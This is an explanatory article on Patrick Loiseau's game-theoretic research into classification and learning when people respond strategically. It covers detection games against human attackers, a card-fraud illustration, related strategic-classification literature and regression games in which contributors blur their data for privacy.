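# Patrick Loiseau's research on classification and learning when people respond strategically

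## The problem of strategic data and Loiseau's place in the field

Patrick Loiseau is a computer scientist who studies machine learning on data from people with a stake in the outcome. He uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. He is a research director at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, and since March 2022 he has co-headed FairPlay, a team Inria runs with the school ENSAE and the advertising company Criteo. His doctorate was about network traffic, and he came to game theory as a postdoctoral researcher.

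Loiseau's work on learning questions the assumption that new cases will come from the same source as old ones, whichever rule the learner picks. A learning algorithm fits a rule to past examples, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid. Theoretical guarantees of good results on new cases depend on this assumption. It is harmless for photographs of cats, which don't change in response to a cat detector, but spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts to catch them. In *Classification from strategic data*, a talk of October 2015, Loiseau argued that the assumption fails wherever people generate or provide the data and care what the algorithm does with it.

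Loiseau (2016) gave data from people who respond strategically the name "strategic data" in *Combining game theory and statistical learning for security, privacy and network systems*, the habilitation thesis that qualified him to supervise research in France. The usual learner looks for a rule f such that f(x) matches the true label y as often as possible, where the pairs (x, y) come from a fixed distribution D. With strategic data, the distribution depends on the rule and becomes D(f). A rule that fits past data perfectly may therefore do badly later simply because using it changed the data.

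The thesis deals with strategic data from two sources, attackers who try to evade a detector and users who blur what they reveal because they worry about privacy. In both cases, Loiseau planned to write down what the people and the learner want, solve the game between them, and derive the learning algorithm from the solution. He hoped for a general theory, with counterparts to the standard results on how many examples a learner needs, and he called his findings up to then "very preliminary answers". The thesis also proposes a separate line of research on fairness and transparency, which his later model of candidates in a selection combines with the work on strategic data.

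### Best responses and equilibria

A guard can watch one of two doors, and an intruder will try one of them. The loot is worth 3 behind door A and 1 behind door B, but an intruder who runs into the guard gets nothing. A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the guard always watches A, the intruder's best response is B. The guard's best response to that is to watch B, but then the intruder does better by going back to A. Whatever pair of fixed choices they make, one of them would do better by switching.

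A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here it exists only in mixed strategies, where players pick their actions at random with chosen probabilities. Suppose the guard watches A three times in four. The intruder then expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from door A and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from door B, and has no reason to prefer either. If the intruder tries A one time in four, the guard's expected loss is the same whichever door the guard watches.

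Oddly, the guard's "three in four" comes from the intruder's gains. Loiseau emphasises this in the thesis because it distinguishes game theory from ordinary optimisation. If the intruder had a fixed habit, the guard would consider only their own losses and would watch one door all night.

In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds. For example, a bank publishes its lending criteria and applicants respond to them. Committing can help the bank because it can anticipate the applicants' response when it chooses the criteria, but the model makes sense only if the other side can observe the commitment. Loiseau objects that the model fits cybersecurity badly, since attackers often do not know the defender's strategy, and he looks for a Nash equilibrium in his own detection games instead. In *Strategic ML*, a tutorial on the field, Rosenfeld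 (2024) calls the order of play a crucial modelling choice and tells modellers to choose it carefully.

### The standard model

Strategic classification is classification in which people change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision from a classifier they know or can anticipate. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a paper for a 2016 conference, gave the field its reference model. It opens with the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit pupils by the number of books at home. Because books are cheap, parents fill the attic with unread ones, and the number of books stops predicting much about how well a child will do.

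The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features x, sees f, and moves to the point y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of the move. Jury succeeds when f(y) matches the true label of x, and chooses f knowing how Contestant will respond. People whom f already accepts therefore stay where they are. People whom f rejects make the lowest-cost move that would get them accepted, if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

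Suppose the only feature is a score from 0 to 100, applicants are spread evenly over that range, and those at 50 or above are truly qualified. The classifier accepts every score at or above a threshold. Acceptance is worth 1 and each point of movement costs 0.1, so nobody will move more than 10 points. (In Hardt and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 2, because the label goes from −1 to +1. Their model also rules out moves that exactly break even, which this example allows.)

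With the threshold at 50, everyone who starts at 40 or above gets in. An applicant at 43 spends 0.7 to reach 50 and comes out 0.3 ahead. The classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all applicants, those who started between 40 and 50. If the threshold rises to 60, the applicant at 43 would have to spend 1.7 and doesn't try. Only people who start at 50 or above find it worthwhile to reach 60, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But an applicant at 52, who is qualified and would have been accepted under the lower threshold without spending anything, must now spend 0.8. Under either threshold a tenth of the applicants spend something, 0.5 on average, but raising it from 50 to 60 shifts all of that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

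Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure of this cost in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They defined a classifier's social burden as the least cost at which a person can win acceptance, averaged over the truly qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 in their model, as in the example, where the burden is zero with the threshold at 50 and 0.1 with the threshold at 60. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 halves the error rate, to 5%, but raises the burden to only 0.025, so most of the burden comes with the last gains in accuracy, between 55 and 60.

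Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If lowering one's score takes no effort and raising it further takes more, then any classifier more accurate than the naive one also imposes a greater burden. The most accurate classifier, the Stackelberg solution, imposes the greatest burden of any threshold worth considering. They also show that the burden can be greater for a disadvantaged group, and that the gap widens as the institution's accuracy improves. These results don't determine where between 50 and 60 an institution should set its threshold, because that depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does, and the model weights all errors equally.

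The usual fairness checks don't catch the problem either. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, a 2025 paper on recourse, points out that accepting the same share of qualified people from every group does not guarantee similar burdens. In the example, if the qualified members of one group all score 52 and those of another all score 70, a threshold of 60 admits all of them, but each qualified member of the first group bears a burden of 0.8, while those in the second bear none.

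Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a classifier as close to the optimum as one likes when costs are separable, meaning that a move costs the difference between a value attached to the destination and one attached to the starting point. The example has costs of this kind. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless many famously difficult problems also have one.

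### Retraining instead of anticipating

Many organisations take the simpler approach of deploying a rule and retraining it when it goes wrong. In the example, a bank that starts with a threshold of 50 will see scores pile up at exactly 50 and find that the people in the pile do not repay. It then moves the threshold just above the pile, applicants raise their scores to match, and this repeats as long as the pile holds more unqualified people than qualified ones. At 55 the two groups are equal, so another small rise would turn away as many good borrowers as bad ones. The bank stops there, with 5% of its decisions still wrong. To get to 60, it would have to anticipate how applicants will respond.

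Perdomo and colleagues studied loops like this one in 2020 as performative prediction, which is prediction that influences what it predicts. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data it brings about. In the example, every threshold from 55 to 60 is stable, but only 60 makes no errors. Podimata's survey of the area, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), explains how this framework differs from strategic classification: it assumes that the data shift smoothly as the model changes, and does not derive the shift from people's aims. Performative prediction is the broader framework, but the strategic case is still not easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) includes a proof that no fast algorithm can find even a local optimum in strategic classification, one that small changes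 cannot improve, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

### Attackers, applicants and people who really improve

The hostile case has the longer history. Adversarial classification is classification meant to detect attackers who choose their data to avoid detection. Loiseau's thesis traces it to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. In 2009, Nelson and colleagues showed that a spammer who controlled 1% of the training messages for the spam filter SpamBayes could make the filter useless.

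Early models of the problem were zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues found this a poor fit because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Brückner and Scheffer introduced the Stackelberg model to adversarial learning in 2011, for linear classifiers and one cost, the squared distance moved. Loiseau objected that their line of work restricts the classifiers in advance and so cannot establish which classifier is best.

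An applicant and an attacker behave differently even when the mathematics looks alike. In Rosenfeld's comparison, the person in a strategic model moves only if necessary and then as little as possible, while the opponent in a typical adversarial model always moves as far as the budget allows. But the two settings overlap. Hardt and colleagues tested their strategic classification method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, which would ordinarily be called a detection problem.

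In the standard model, a person's true label never changes, so every change to their features counts as gaming. Podimata's survey distinguishes gaming from improvement by whether the changed features cause the outcome being predicted. Paying off a debt makes a borrower more creditworthy, whereas opening another credit card may raise the borrower's score without changing the likelihood of default.

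The distinction can reverse the advice about where to set the threshold. Suppose the points in the example come from studying rather than tricks. The applicant who climbs from 43 to 50 is then qualified, so a threshold of 50 makes no errors. A threshold of 60 would burden qualified applicants and give the applicant at 43 no reason to study. A designer therefore has to know which features cause qualification before choosing a threshold. Miller and colleagues showed in 2020 that designing a rule that rewards improvement and discourages gaming amounts to working out the causal structure of the situation, which is seldom easy.

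### Evidence and the present state of the field

Nearly all of this work is theoretical, and the tests mostly use real data with simulated responses. The main exception is a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They built a smartphone app that imitates the apps of digital lenders, which judge borrowers by how they use their phones. According to the first version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), 1,557 people took part.

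The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. They paid participants for particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week, and recorded how far each behaviour shifted. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming. The researchers used these measurements to train a linear rule that accounts for manipulation, and they also trained a standard rule that treats behaviour as fixed. They then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners.

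The rule that accounted for manipulation classified people more accurately on average than the standard rule. Telling participants exactly how a rule worked reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the other rule's by 9.3%. The estimates are rough (the standard errors are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points), and the payments were small, about the size of a typical digital loan. Still, the participants were real people with money at stake, and the result weakens the usual case for keeping such rules secret.

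In the threshold model, only people just below the threshold have a reason to change their behaviour. The experiment differs in that its rule produces a score, and participants gain from every extra point. With costs that grow as the square of the change, how much each person changes depends on the rule and their own costs, not on where they started.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model how lenders and borrowers behave in the long run when they keep copying whatever has worked for others like them. A lender gains 10 from a loan that is repaid and loses 50 on a default, and half of the borrowers are good. If moderate lenders cannot detect faking, every starting point they tried ends with all lenders strict, all good borrowers paying to look better than they need to, and all bad borrowers faking. If moderate lenders always detect faking,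 96% of starting points lead to moderate lenders, good borrowers who pay nothing extra, and bad borrowers who improve.

Because perfect detection is hard to achieve, Couto and colleagues also study recourse, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to change. Recourse encourages improvement, but from some starting points it also sets off cycles of leniency and faking. They also find that faster retraining can make gaming by unqualified borrowers more common. The idea that bad borrowers fake forever deserves some caution, since the main model lets them choose only between faking and improving, without the option of doing nothing.

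Work from 2026 shows that much remains open. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, note that most algorithms still handle only linear classifiers, and propose a method for training non-linear ones. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) describes a very simple family of classifiers that becomes impossible to learn from examples once people respond strategically. Podimata's survey reports results in the opposite direction for models that list in advance which moves each person can make, so learnability seems to depend on which moves the model permits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit. Podimata has a more basic worry, that the field has not yet found a concrete domain in which to apply its theory and compare it with other methods.

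### Where Loiseau's models fit

Loiseau's three models share the starting point of this literature, that people respond to the learner, but each describes a different response.

| Model | Who acts | What they can change | What they want | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard strategic classification | Applicants | Their features, at a cost | Acceptance | The learner, who publishes the classifier |
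| Detection games | An attacker | The data that the detector sees | The gains of the attack, without detection | Neither side: attacker and defender choose at the same time |
| Regression games | Contributors of data | How precise their data are | An accurate common estimate, at little cost to themselves | The contributors choose together, knowing how the analyst will combine the data |
| Selection contest | Candidates | Their effort | A place | The candidates, before the selection |

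Each of the last three rows breaks a different assumption of the standard model, as listed in Rosenfeld's tutorial. In the selection contest, people do not respond independently, because places are limited and one candidate's effort lowers another's chances. Their effort is also real improvement, unlike the unread books, which are gaming. In the regression games, people do not alter their features, and they partly share the learner's aim. These games belong to the neighbouring literature on people who tamper with the label or response, which Podimata's survey leaves out.

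Only the detection games are strictly classification games, in which a learner sorts cases into two classes and an opponent wants to be misclassified. Unlike the standard model, they do not assume that the classifier is public. They also did not develop from that model, since Loiseau published the first versions with Lemonia Dritsoula and John Musacchio in 2012, three years before Hardt and colleagues wrote it down.

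## Designing a classifier when attackers adapt

*A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012) presents the first of Loiseau's detection games, in which a defender counts attacks on a file server to tell a spy from a spammer. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio assumed that the defender would set a cutoff on the count. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2017), they let the defender use any classifier and proved that the defender needs only cutoffs.

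### The detection game

The defender observes someone's behaviour as a data point v from a finite set V. With probability p this person is an attacker, and otherwise a normal user who does not react to the classifier. The attacker gains R(v) from data point v, and loses c_d if the classifier flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses c_fa for each normal user the classifier flags. Both sides know all these numbers and choose at the same time.

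Suppose that users of a company's server can copy files at four levels of activity, worth 2, 4, 7 and 9 to an intruder. One user in five is an intruder, and c_d and c_fa are both 10. The Nash equilibrium looks like this:

| Reward to an intruder | Share of normal users | Share of intruders | Chance of a flag | Intruder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 0 | 4 |
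| 7 | 10% | 40% | 0.3 | 4 |
| 9 | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 4 |

With four data points, there are 2^4 = 16 possible classifiers, because a classifier can flag or pass each point, and the defender may also choose among the 16 at random. But the defender's choice affects the intruder's payoff and the number of false alarms only through each point's detection probability, which is the chance that the randomized classifier flags that point as an attack. Two ways of randomizing that have the same detection probabilities therefore give the same payoffs, so the defender only has to choose four probabilities.

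These probabilities have to rise with the reward. Intruders will use both the 7 and the 9 only if they expect to gain equally from each, so the defender must flag the 9 more often, by just enough to cancel its extra value. Flagging a level that intruders never use would produce only false alarms.

Threshold classifiers can produce any set of detection probabilities that rises in this way. A threshold classifier flags every data point whose score, here the reward, reaches a cutoff. In the example, the defender flags everything worth 7 or more with probability 0.3, flags only the 9 with probability 0.2, and otherwise flags nothing, so the 9 is detected with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The defender needs at most |V| + 1 classifiers instead of 2^|V|: one threshold per data point, plus the option of flagging nothing. With 30 data points, that is 31 instead of more than a billion.

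In general, the defender uses the threshold at reward r_i with probability (r_i − r_(i−1))/c_d, where r_(i−1) is the next lower reward. In the example, this probability is (7 − 4)/10 = 0.3. Only the lowest threshold in use and the option of flagging nothing can have probabilities that don't follow this formula.

The attacker copies part of normal behaviour, scaled by ((1 − p)/p)(c_fa/c_d), which is 4 in the example. The probability of an attack with reward r_i is its frequency among normal users times this factor. At that rate, the defender gains as much from catching intruders at a given level as it loses from false alarms there, so it has no reason to flag that level more or less often. The rule may not hold for the least and the most rewarding attacks in use. In the example, the remaining 40% of the attack probability goes to the level worth 4.

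The defender lets half of the worst attacks through even though only 5% of normal users behave that way, which Dritsoula and colleagues find counter-intuitive. Flagging the 9 more often would just move intruders to the 4 and the 7, and the extra false alarms would remain.

In practice, the result means the score should combine features according to their value to the attacker. A standard method such as logistic regression fixes the shape of the boundary in advance, so if the attacker's rewards do not have that shape, training cannot make the classifier optimal.

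### What a second feature is worth

Dritsoula and colleagues used the model to study whether a defender should pay for more data. In their experiment, a user accesses a valuable server zero, one or two times and scans other machines with either a low or a high rate of failed connections. An attacker finds more targets at the high rate, which is worth 4.1 to them, compared with 2 for the low rate. Each access to the server adds 1. One user in five is an attacker, and 20% of normal users have a high rate. Detection and false alarms each carry a penalty of 1.

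They compared four scenarios that differ in whether the defender uses the second feature (the failure rate) and in what the attacker knows. The losses below are calculated from their parameters, not quoted from the paper.

| Scenario | Defender's loss per attacker |
|---|---|
| The defender uses only the number of accesses, and the attacker knows it | 5.46 |
| The defender adds the failure rate, and the attacker does not know | 4.87 |
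| The attacker finds out and adapts, and the defender does not react | 5.51 |
| Both sides know that the defender uses both features | 5.17 |

(The one-feature game has several equilibria. The second and third rows assume the one in which the attacker accesses the server twice 36% of the time and once otherwise.)

The second feature saves the defender 0.59 while it is secret and 0.29 once both sides have adjusted to it. A defender who fails to adjust ends up slightly worse off than without the feature. In the final equilibrium, the attacker gains 5.1, the same as with one feature, so the defender's whole benefit comes from fewer false alarms.

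### Attackers who gain nothing if the defender catches them

In the 2017 model, the attacker keeps the reward even if the classifier flags the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues concede that this does not fit spam filtering, because a spammer gains nothing from a message that the filter hides. It fits malware in an app store better, since the app has already made money by the time the store removes it. The model also assumes the same penalty for detection for every attack, so it does not fit tax fraud, where the fine usually grows with the amount.

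*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removed both restrictions and also allowed for attackers whose aims the defender does not know. An attacker of type i gains U_i^u(v) if the classifier misses data point v and loses U_i^d(v) if it flags v. The defender knows how common each type is but not which type is behind a given attack, which makes this a Bayesian game.

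Suppose the defender wants to hold type i to an expected gain of at most G_i. With detection probability π, data point v brings that attacker U_i^u(v) − π(U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)) on average. To keep this at or below G_i, π must be at least (U_i^u(v) − G_i)/(U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)). Since extra flags mean extra false alarms, the defender should use the lowest probability that holds down every type:

π_G(v) = max{0, max_i (U_i^u(v) − G_i)/(U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))}

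The earlier game is the case with one type, where the denominator is always c_d. With G = 4, the formula gives the detection probabilities in the file-server example.

The defender now only has to choose one number per attacker type, the ceiling G_i, however many data points there are. The best ceilings minimise the attackers' gains plus the losses from false alarms. Some combinations of ceilings are impossible to meet exactly, because holding down one type can push another below its own ceiling, but Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the best combination can always be met exactly. To apply the rule, the defender draws a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags v if π_G(v) is at least t.

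### A card-fraud illustration

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated the rule with a public set of 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, about 0.172% of which were fraudulent. They used only each payment's amount, A. A thief gains A if the bank misses the fraud and nothing if the bank flags it. Flagging an honest payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount, where ℓ is called the false-alarm factor.

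The formula then becomes π = max(0, 1 − G/A). The bank never flags payments below G. A larger payment gets through with probability G/A, so the thief's expected gain is A × G/A = G, whatever the amount. With ℓ = 0.006, the bank flags a €700 payment with probability about 0.9, so G is about €70. With ℓ = 0.074, the probability is about 0.1 and G is about €630.

Roussillon and Loiseau found G numerically, but a short calculation that is not in their paper shows what determines it. Let p_a be the share of payments that are fraudulent. Raising G by €1 costs the bank €1 for every fraud, or p_a per payment on average. An honest payment of amount A above G costs the bank ℓA(1 − G/A) = ℓ(A − G) in expected false alarms, so the same €1 saves ℓ on each of them. The two effects balance when

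P(A > G) = p_a/((1 − p_a)ℓ),

where P(A > G) is the share of honest payments above G. For ℓ = 0.006 this share is about 29%, and for ℓ = 0.074 it is about 2.3%. If ℓ is below about 0.0017, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bank should flag everything. That agrees with an experiment in the paper's appendix on artificial payment data, in which the best strategy at ℓ = 0.001 was to treat every payment as an attack.

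Roussillon and Loiseau used real payments but replaced the recorded frauds with simulated attackers who always make a best response, so this is not a field test. They offer it as an illustration rather than a system that a bank could install.

### Learning the ceilings from data

The defender does not need to know in advance how normal users behave or how common each type of attacker is. Instead, the defender can use sample average approximation, which replaces the true averages with averages over N labelled examples and finds the best ceilings for those examples. The computation grows with N and not with |V|, the number of possible data points, which exceeds a billion with just 30 yes-or-no features. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the chance of missing the exact optimum eventually shrinks exponentially as N grows, although the rate may be very slow.

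In their simulations, the method needed far fewer examples to get close to the optimum than to reach it. In one game with four types of attacker, 19 yes-or-no features and payoffs drawn at random, 100 examples were enough for a nearly optimal result, though the method never found the exact optimum.

They also studied a defender who starts without data and learns from one case at a time. After each attack by type i, the defender lowers G_i a little. After a normal case that had some chance of a flag, the defender raises the ceiling responsible for it. Regret is the defender's total loss minus the loss under the best fixed rule, with attackers responding to whichever rule is in use. After T cases, the regret is at most

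D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2)L².

If the defender learned a separate detection probability for every data point, D² would be |V|. If the defender learns the ceilings instead, D is the distance between the ceilings' lowest and highest possible values, and L depends on the ratio of false-alarm costs to what attackers have at stake. Neither D nor L grows merely because there are more data points.

The guarantee can still be weak. In the card example, the largest payment is €25,691, so G could be anywhere from zero to that amount. Even after rescaling this range to length 1, the bound guarantees an average regret below €1 per payment only after about 1.5 billion payments. The method also requires the defender to learn afterwards whether each case was an attack, and of which type, even when an attack got through.

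### When evidence accumulates

A defender should make fewer mistakes with more observations of the same source. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, calculated how fast the errors fall. In their model, a normal source produces n independent observations from a known distribution p. An attacker instead picks a distribution q from a set Q, at a cost c(q). The defender decides once, after seeing all n observations. The attacker wants to escape detection while keeping c(q) low, and the defender minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms.

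Nobody knows how to compute the equilibrium of this game in general, but Yasodharan and Loiseau still determined how fast the error falls as the number of observations, n, grows. With enough observations the defender detects nearly every attack, so the attacker gains little from disguise and chooses a distribution close to the cheapest one, q*. The error then falls exponentially with n, at the same rate as in the textbook problem of telling p from q*.

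For example, suppose a normal source produces a 1 half the time and the attacker's cheapest option produces a 1 80% of the time. With n observations, the error shrinks roughly like e^(−0.054n), so about 43 more observations cut it tenfold.

The result requires every distribution in Q to be statistically closer to q* than to p. Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example where this fails, with an attacker who can produce 1s at any rate from 60% to 90% and finds 90% easiest. Rates near 60% look more like normal behaviour than like the easiest attack, so using them can be worth the extra effort. The theorem's formula would give an exponent of 0.111, but in the simulation it was about 0.032, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 72 observations instead of 21. A later paper, *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022), reports that Zhang and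 Zou extended the model to sequential testing, where the defender also decides when to stop observing.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The weakest assumption is that the defender knows what attackers gain. *Adversarial classification* (2018) says it is unrealistic to assume that both sides know each other's payoffs, and proposes an alternative called adversarial risk analysis. Roussillon and Loiseau relax this assumption only partly, because their defender still needs a complete list of attacker types and each type's payoffs.

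A small mistake in those payoffs can be expensive. Suppose the bank sets G at €70, believing that thieves get nothing from a flagged payment, when they actually keep a tenth of it. Thieves then gain more from larger payments, so their best choice is the largest. For a payment of €25,691, the thief's expected gain is about €2,600 instead of €70.

The theory also requires the two sides' interests to be nearly opposed. In the detection games, they are opposed except for the defender's losses from false alarms, which the attacker cannot influence, so each side has the same best responses as in a zero-sum game. The model still fits some cases where interests are less strictly opposed, such as a bank that has to refund a fixed fraction of each theft.

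Because the attacker's and defender's interests are nearly opposed, the choice between a Nash equilibrium and a Stackelberg model also matters less than Loiseau's objection to Stackelberg models might suggest. In the 2021 game, the defender has the same optimal strategies under both. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) similarly shows, for a different game, that if the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain, both sides get the same payoffs whether or not the defender commits first. Without a fixed ratio, committing to a mixed strategy never hurts the defender and may help, while the attacker may gain or lose.

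The assumption that attackers are fully rational is less of a concern. Because of the link to zero-sum games, the defender's equilibrium strategy also maximizes the payoff the defender is guaranteed against any attacker. An attacker who runs a badly tuned script therefore cannot do more damage than a perfectly rational one, although a rule aimed at that script could catch it more often.

### Randomizing when people may deserve acceptance

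In the detection games, only attackers adapt, so the defender can treat any reduction in their gains as a benefit. In strategic classification, the person who adapts may be a qualified applicant, and a rule that makes adapting less worthwhile can harm people who deserve acceptance. A randomized rule may also give different decisions to two people with identical records, which is easier to justify for a fraud alert than for a loan.

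Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, nevertheless argue for randomizing. The best randomized classifier is always at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, because it can put all its probability on a single rule. They give two conditions under which it is strictly better: the best deterministic rule still makes errors, and at least two rules are equally good but no single response is best against both. For instance, a lender might have one rule based on income and another based on savings, so an applicant who wanted to game both would have to manipulate both income and savings. In the loan example with scores from 0 to 100, a threshold of 60 already makes no errors, so randomizing could not improve accuracy.

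Geary and Gouk's proof assumes that an applicant's best response is also the response that causes the classifier the most errors. This is true of attackers and unqualified applicants, but a qualified applicant who prepares for one rule and is judged by the other adds an error that the proof does not account for. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulation may limit the use of randomized classifiers.

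Whether people see the draw before they respond also matters. The detection games rely on secrecy, because an attacker who knew today's threshold would stay just below it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner who faces applicants one after another and reveals the classifier it has drawn. The paper cites a result by Ahmadi and colleagues that hiding the draw can leave the learner with regret that grows in proportion to the number of applicants, while revealing it allows slower growth. Roussillon and Loiseau's online method hides the draw and still has low regret, but their defender knows the attackers' payoffs and learns each attacker's type afterwards, whereas Hutton and colleagues' learner sees only the features that people present after changing them.

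Hutton and colleagues show that when the draw is revealed and some available classifier is perfect, a randomized learner can make fewer mistakes over a short run than the best known guarantee for deterministic learners. Over a long enough run, however, no randomized learner can beat the lower limit on mistakes that applies to deterministic ones.

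## Learning from people who choose how precise their data are

Unlike attackers, the people in Loiseau's second model want the learner to succeed. A patient in a medical study may benefit from its findings and still prefer not to reveal exactly how much they drink. If the patient gives a less precise answer, the study becomes slightly less accurate for everyone. Stratis Ioannidis and Loiseau introduced the model in *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (2013). *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2019) extended the model and corrected one of its theorems.

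### The regression game

Linear regression estimates how an outcome depends on known features, assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount per unit. For example, an analyst might estimate the coefficients β in a rule y ≈ β·x that predicts a person's blood pressure y from their age and weight x.

The precision λ of an answer is the inverse of the variance of its noise. Generalized least squares gives more precise answers more influence by picking the β that minimises Σ λ_i(y_i − β·x_i)², the sum of squared errors weighted by precision. By Aitken's theorem, no other linear unbiased estimator (a weighted sum of the answers that is right on average) has a lower variance when the precisions are fixed. The Gauss–Markov theorem is the special case where all precisions are equal.

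In the game, the features are public but each person chooses the precision of their own answer. They can refuse to answer, which means λ_i = 0, or give the exact value, which still contains the natural variation between people. Person i wants to minimise

c_i(λ_i) + F(V), where V = (Σ λ_j x_j x_jᵀ)^(−1).

Here c_i is the disclosure cost, which may represent lost privacy or the effort of answering carefully. V is the covariance matrix of the estimate, and F turns it into a single number, the estimation cost, which is the same for everyone. An accurate estimate is therefore a public good that benefits even people who contributed nothing.

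The analyst has to know how precise each answer is. In the final version of *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources*, Gast and colleagues give the example of a hospital that stores the data and adds as much noise as each patient requests. They leave open whether some estimator would make people report their own precision truthfully.

### Finding the equilibrium

A single function captures everyone's best responses:

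Φ(λ) = F(V) + Σ c_j(λ_j).

When one person changes their precision, the only parts of Φ that change are F(V) and that person's own disclosure cost, so Φ changes by exactly as much as that person's total cost. A game with such a function is called a potential game. At the lowest point of Φ, nobody can reduce their own cost by acting alone, so that point is a Nash equilibrium. Gast and colleagues show that Φ is convex, or bowl-shaped, and conclude that there is only one equilibrium with a finite estimation cost. People reach it without having to calculate it if they keep adjusting their precision in response to one another.

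There can also be trivial equilibria, in which the regression is impossible. Fitting a line takes data from at least two people of different ages, so if nobody else contributes, one person gains nothing by starting. A few volunteers who always answer would rule this out.

### Free riding

In the simplest case, the analyst only wants to estimate an average, so there are no features and the variance is 1/Σλ_j. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the papers, suppose each of n people minimises λ_i²/2 + 1/Σλ_j.

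A person who slightly increases their precision loses λ_i per unit and lowers the variance by 1/(Σλ_j)² per unit. At equilibrium the loss equals the reduction in variance and everyone chooses the same λ, so λ = 1/(nλ)². This gives λ = n^(−2/3) and a variance of n^(−1/3). One person alone would choose a precision of 1. With 1,000 people, each chooses only 0.01 and the variance is 0.1, compared with 0.001 if everyone had kept a precision of 1.

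Some blurring is reasonable, since privacy matters to these people, but they blur their data far more than is good for them as a group. If everyone chose a precision of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the variance would be 0.01 and each person's total cost would fall from 0.100 to 0.015. They don't choose the higher precision because each person ignores the benefit to the other 999. Mathematically, Φ includes the estimation cost once, while the group's total cost includes it n times.

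Gast and colleagues measure this waste by the price of stability, which is the total cost at the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the example it is about 6.7. They prove that it is never more than n, and that it is at most n^(q/(p+q)) if multiplying a precision by a factor a multiplies its disclosure cost by at least a^p, and multiplying the variance by a factor a multiplies the estimation cost by a^q. The example has p = 2 and q = 1, so this bound is 1,000^(1/3) = 10. For a given q, the bound is highest when disclosure costs are linear (p = 1), where it equals n^(1/2) if q = 1.

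### What happens in large populations

*A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) proves that adding a participant never makes the estimate of an average worse. Everyone else reduces their precision when a newcomer joins, but never by enough to raise the estimate's variance. This holds even if the newcomer cares more about privacy than anyone else. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much extra participants help when people know their own features but only the distribution of everyone else's.

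If everyone's disclosure cost is λ^p, the estimation cost shrinks like n^(−q(p−1)/(p+q)). The table uses q = 1, which makes the estimation cost behave like a variance.

| Disclosure cost | Variance shrinks like | Growth in n that cuts the variance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| λ | It does not shrink | None is enough |
| λ^1.5 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| λ² | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| λ³ | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
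| λ^10 | n^(−9/11) | 17 times |
| Precision is fixed | n^(−1) | 10 times |

When p is high, small amounts of precision cost very little, so people keep contributing even when their own influence is small. With linear costs, every unit of precision costs the same. Suppose each person minimises cλ_i + 1/Σλ_j. They stop adding precision once 1/(Σλ_j)² falls to c, which happens when the total precision is 1/√c. The variance is then √c, however many people join. For example, if c is 0.01, the variance is 0.1 whether ten people or ten million take part.

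The estimator then loses consistency, the property that an estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. Effort naturally grows linearly with precision when people average repeated measurements that each take the same effort.

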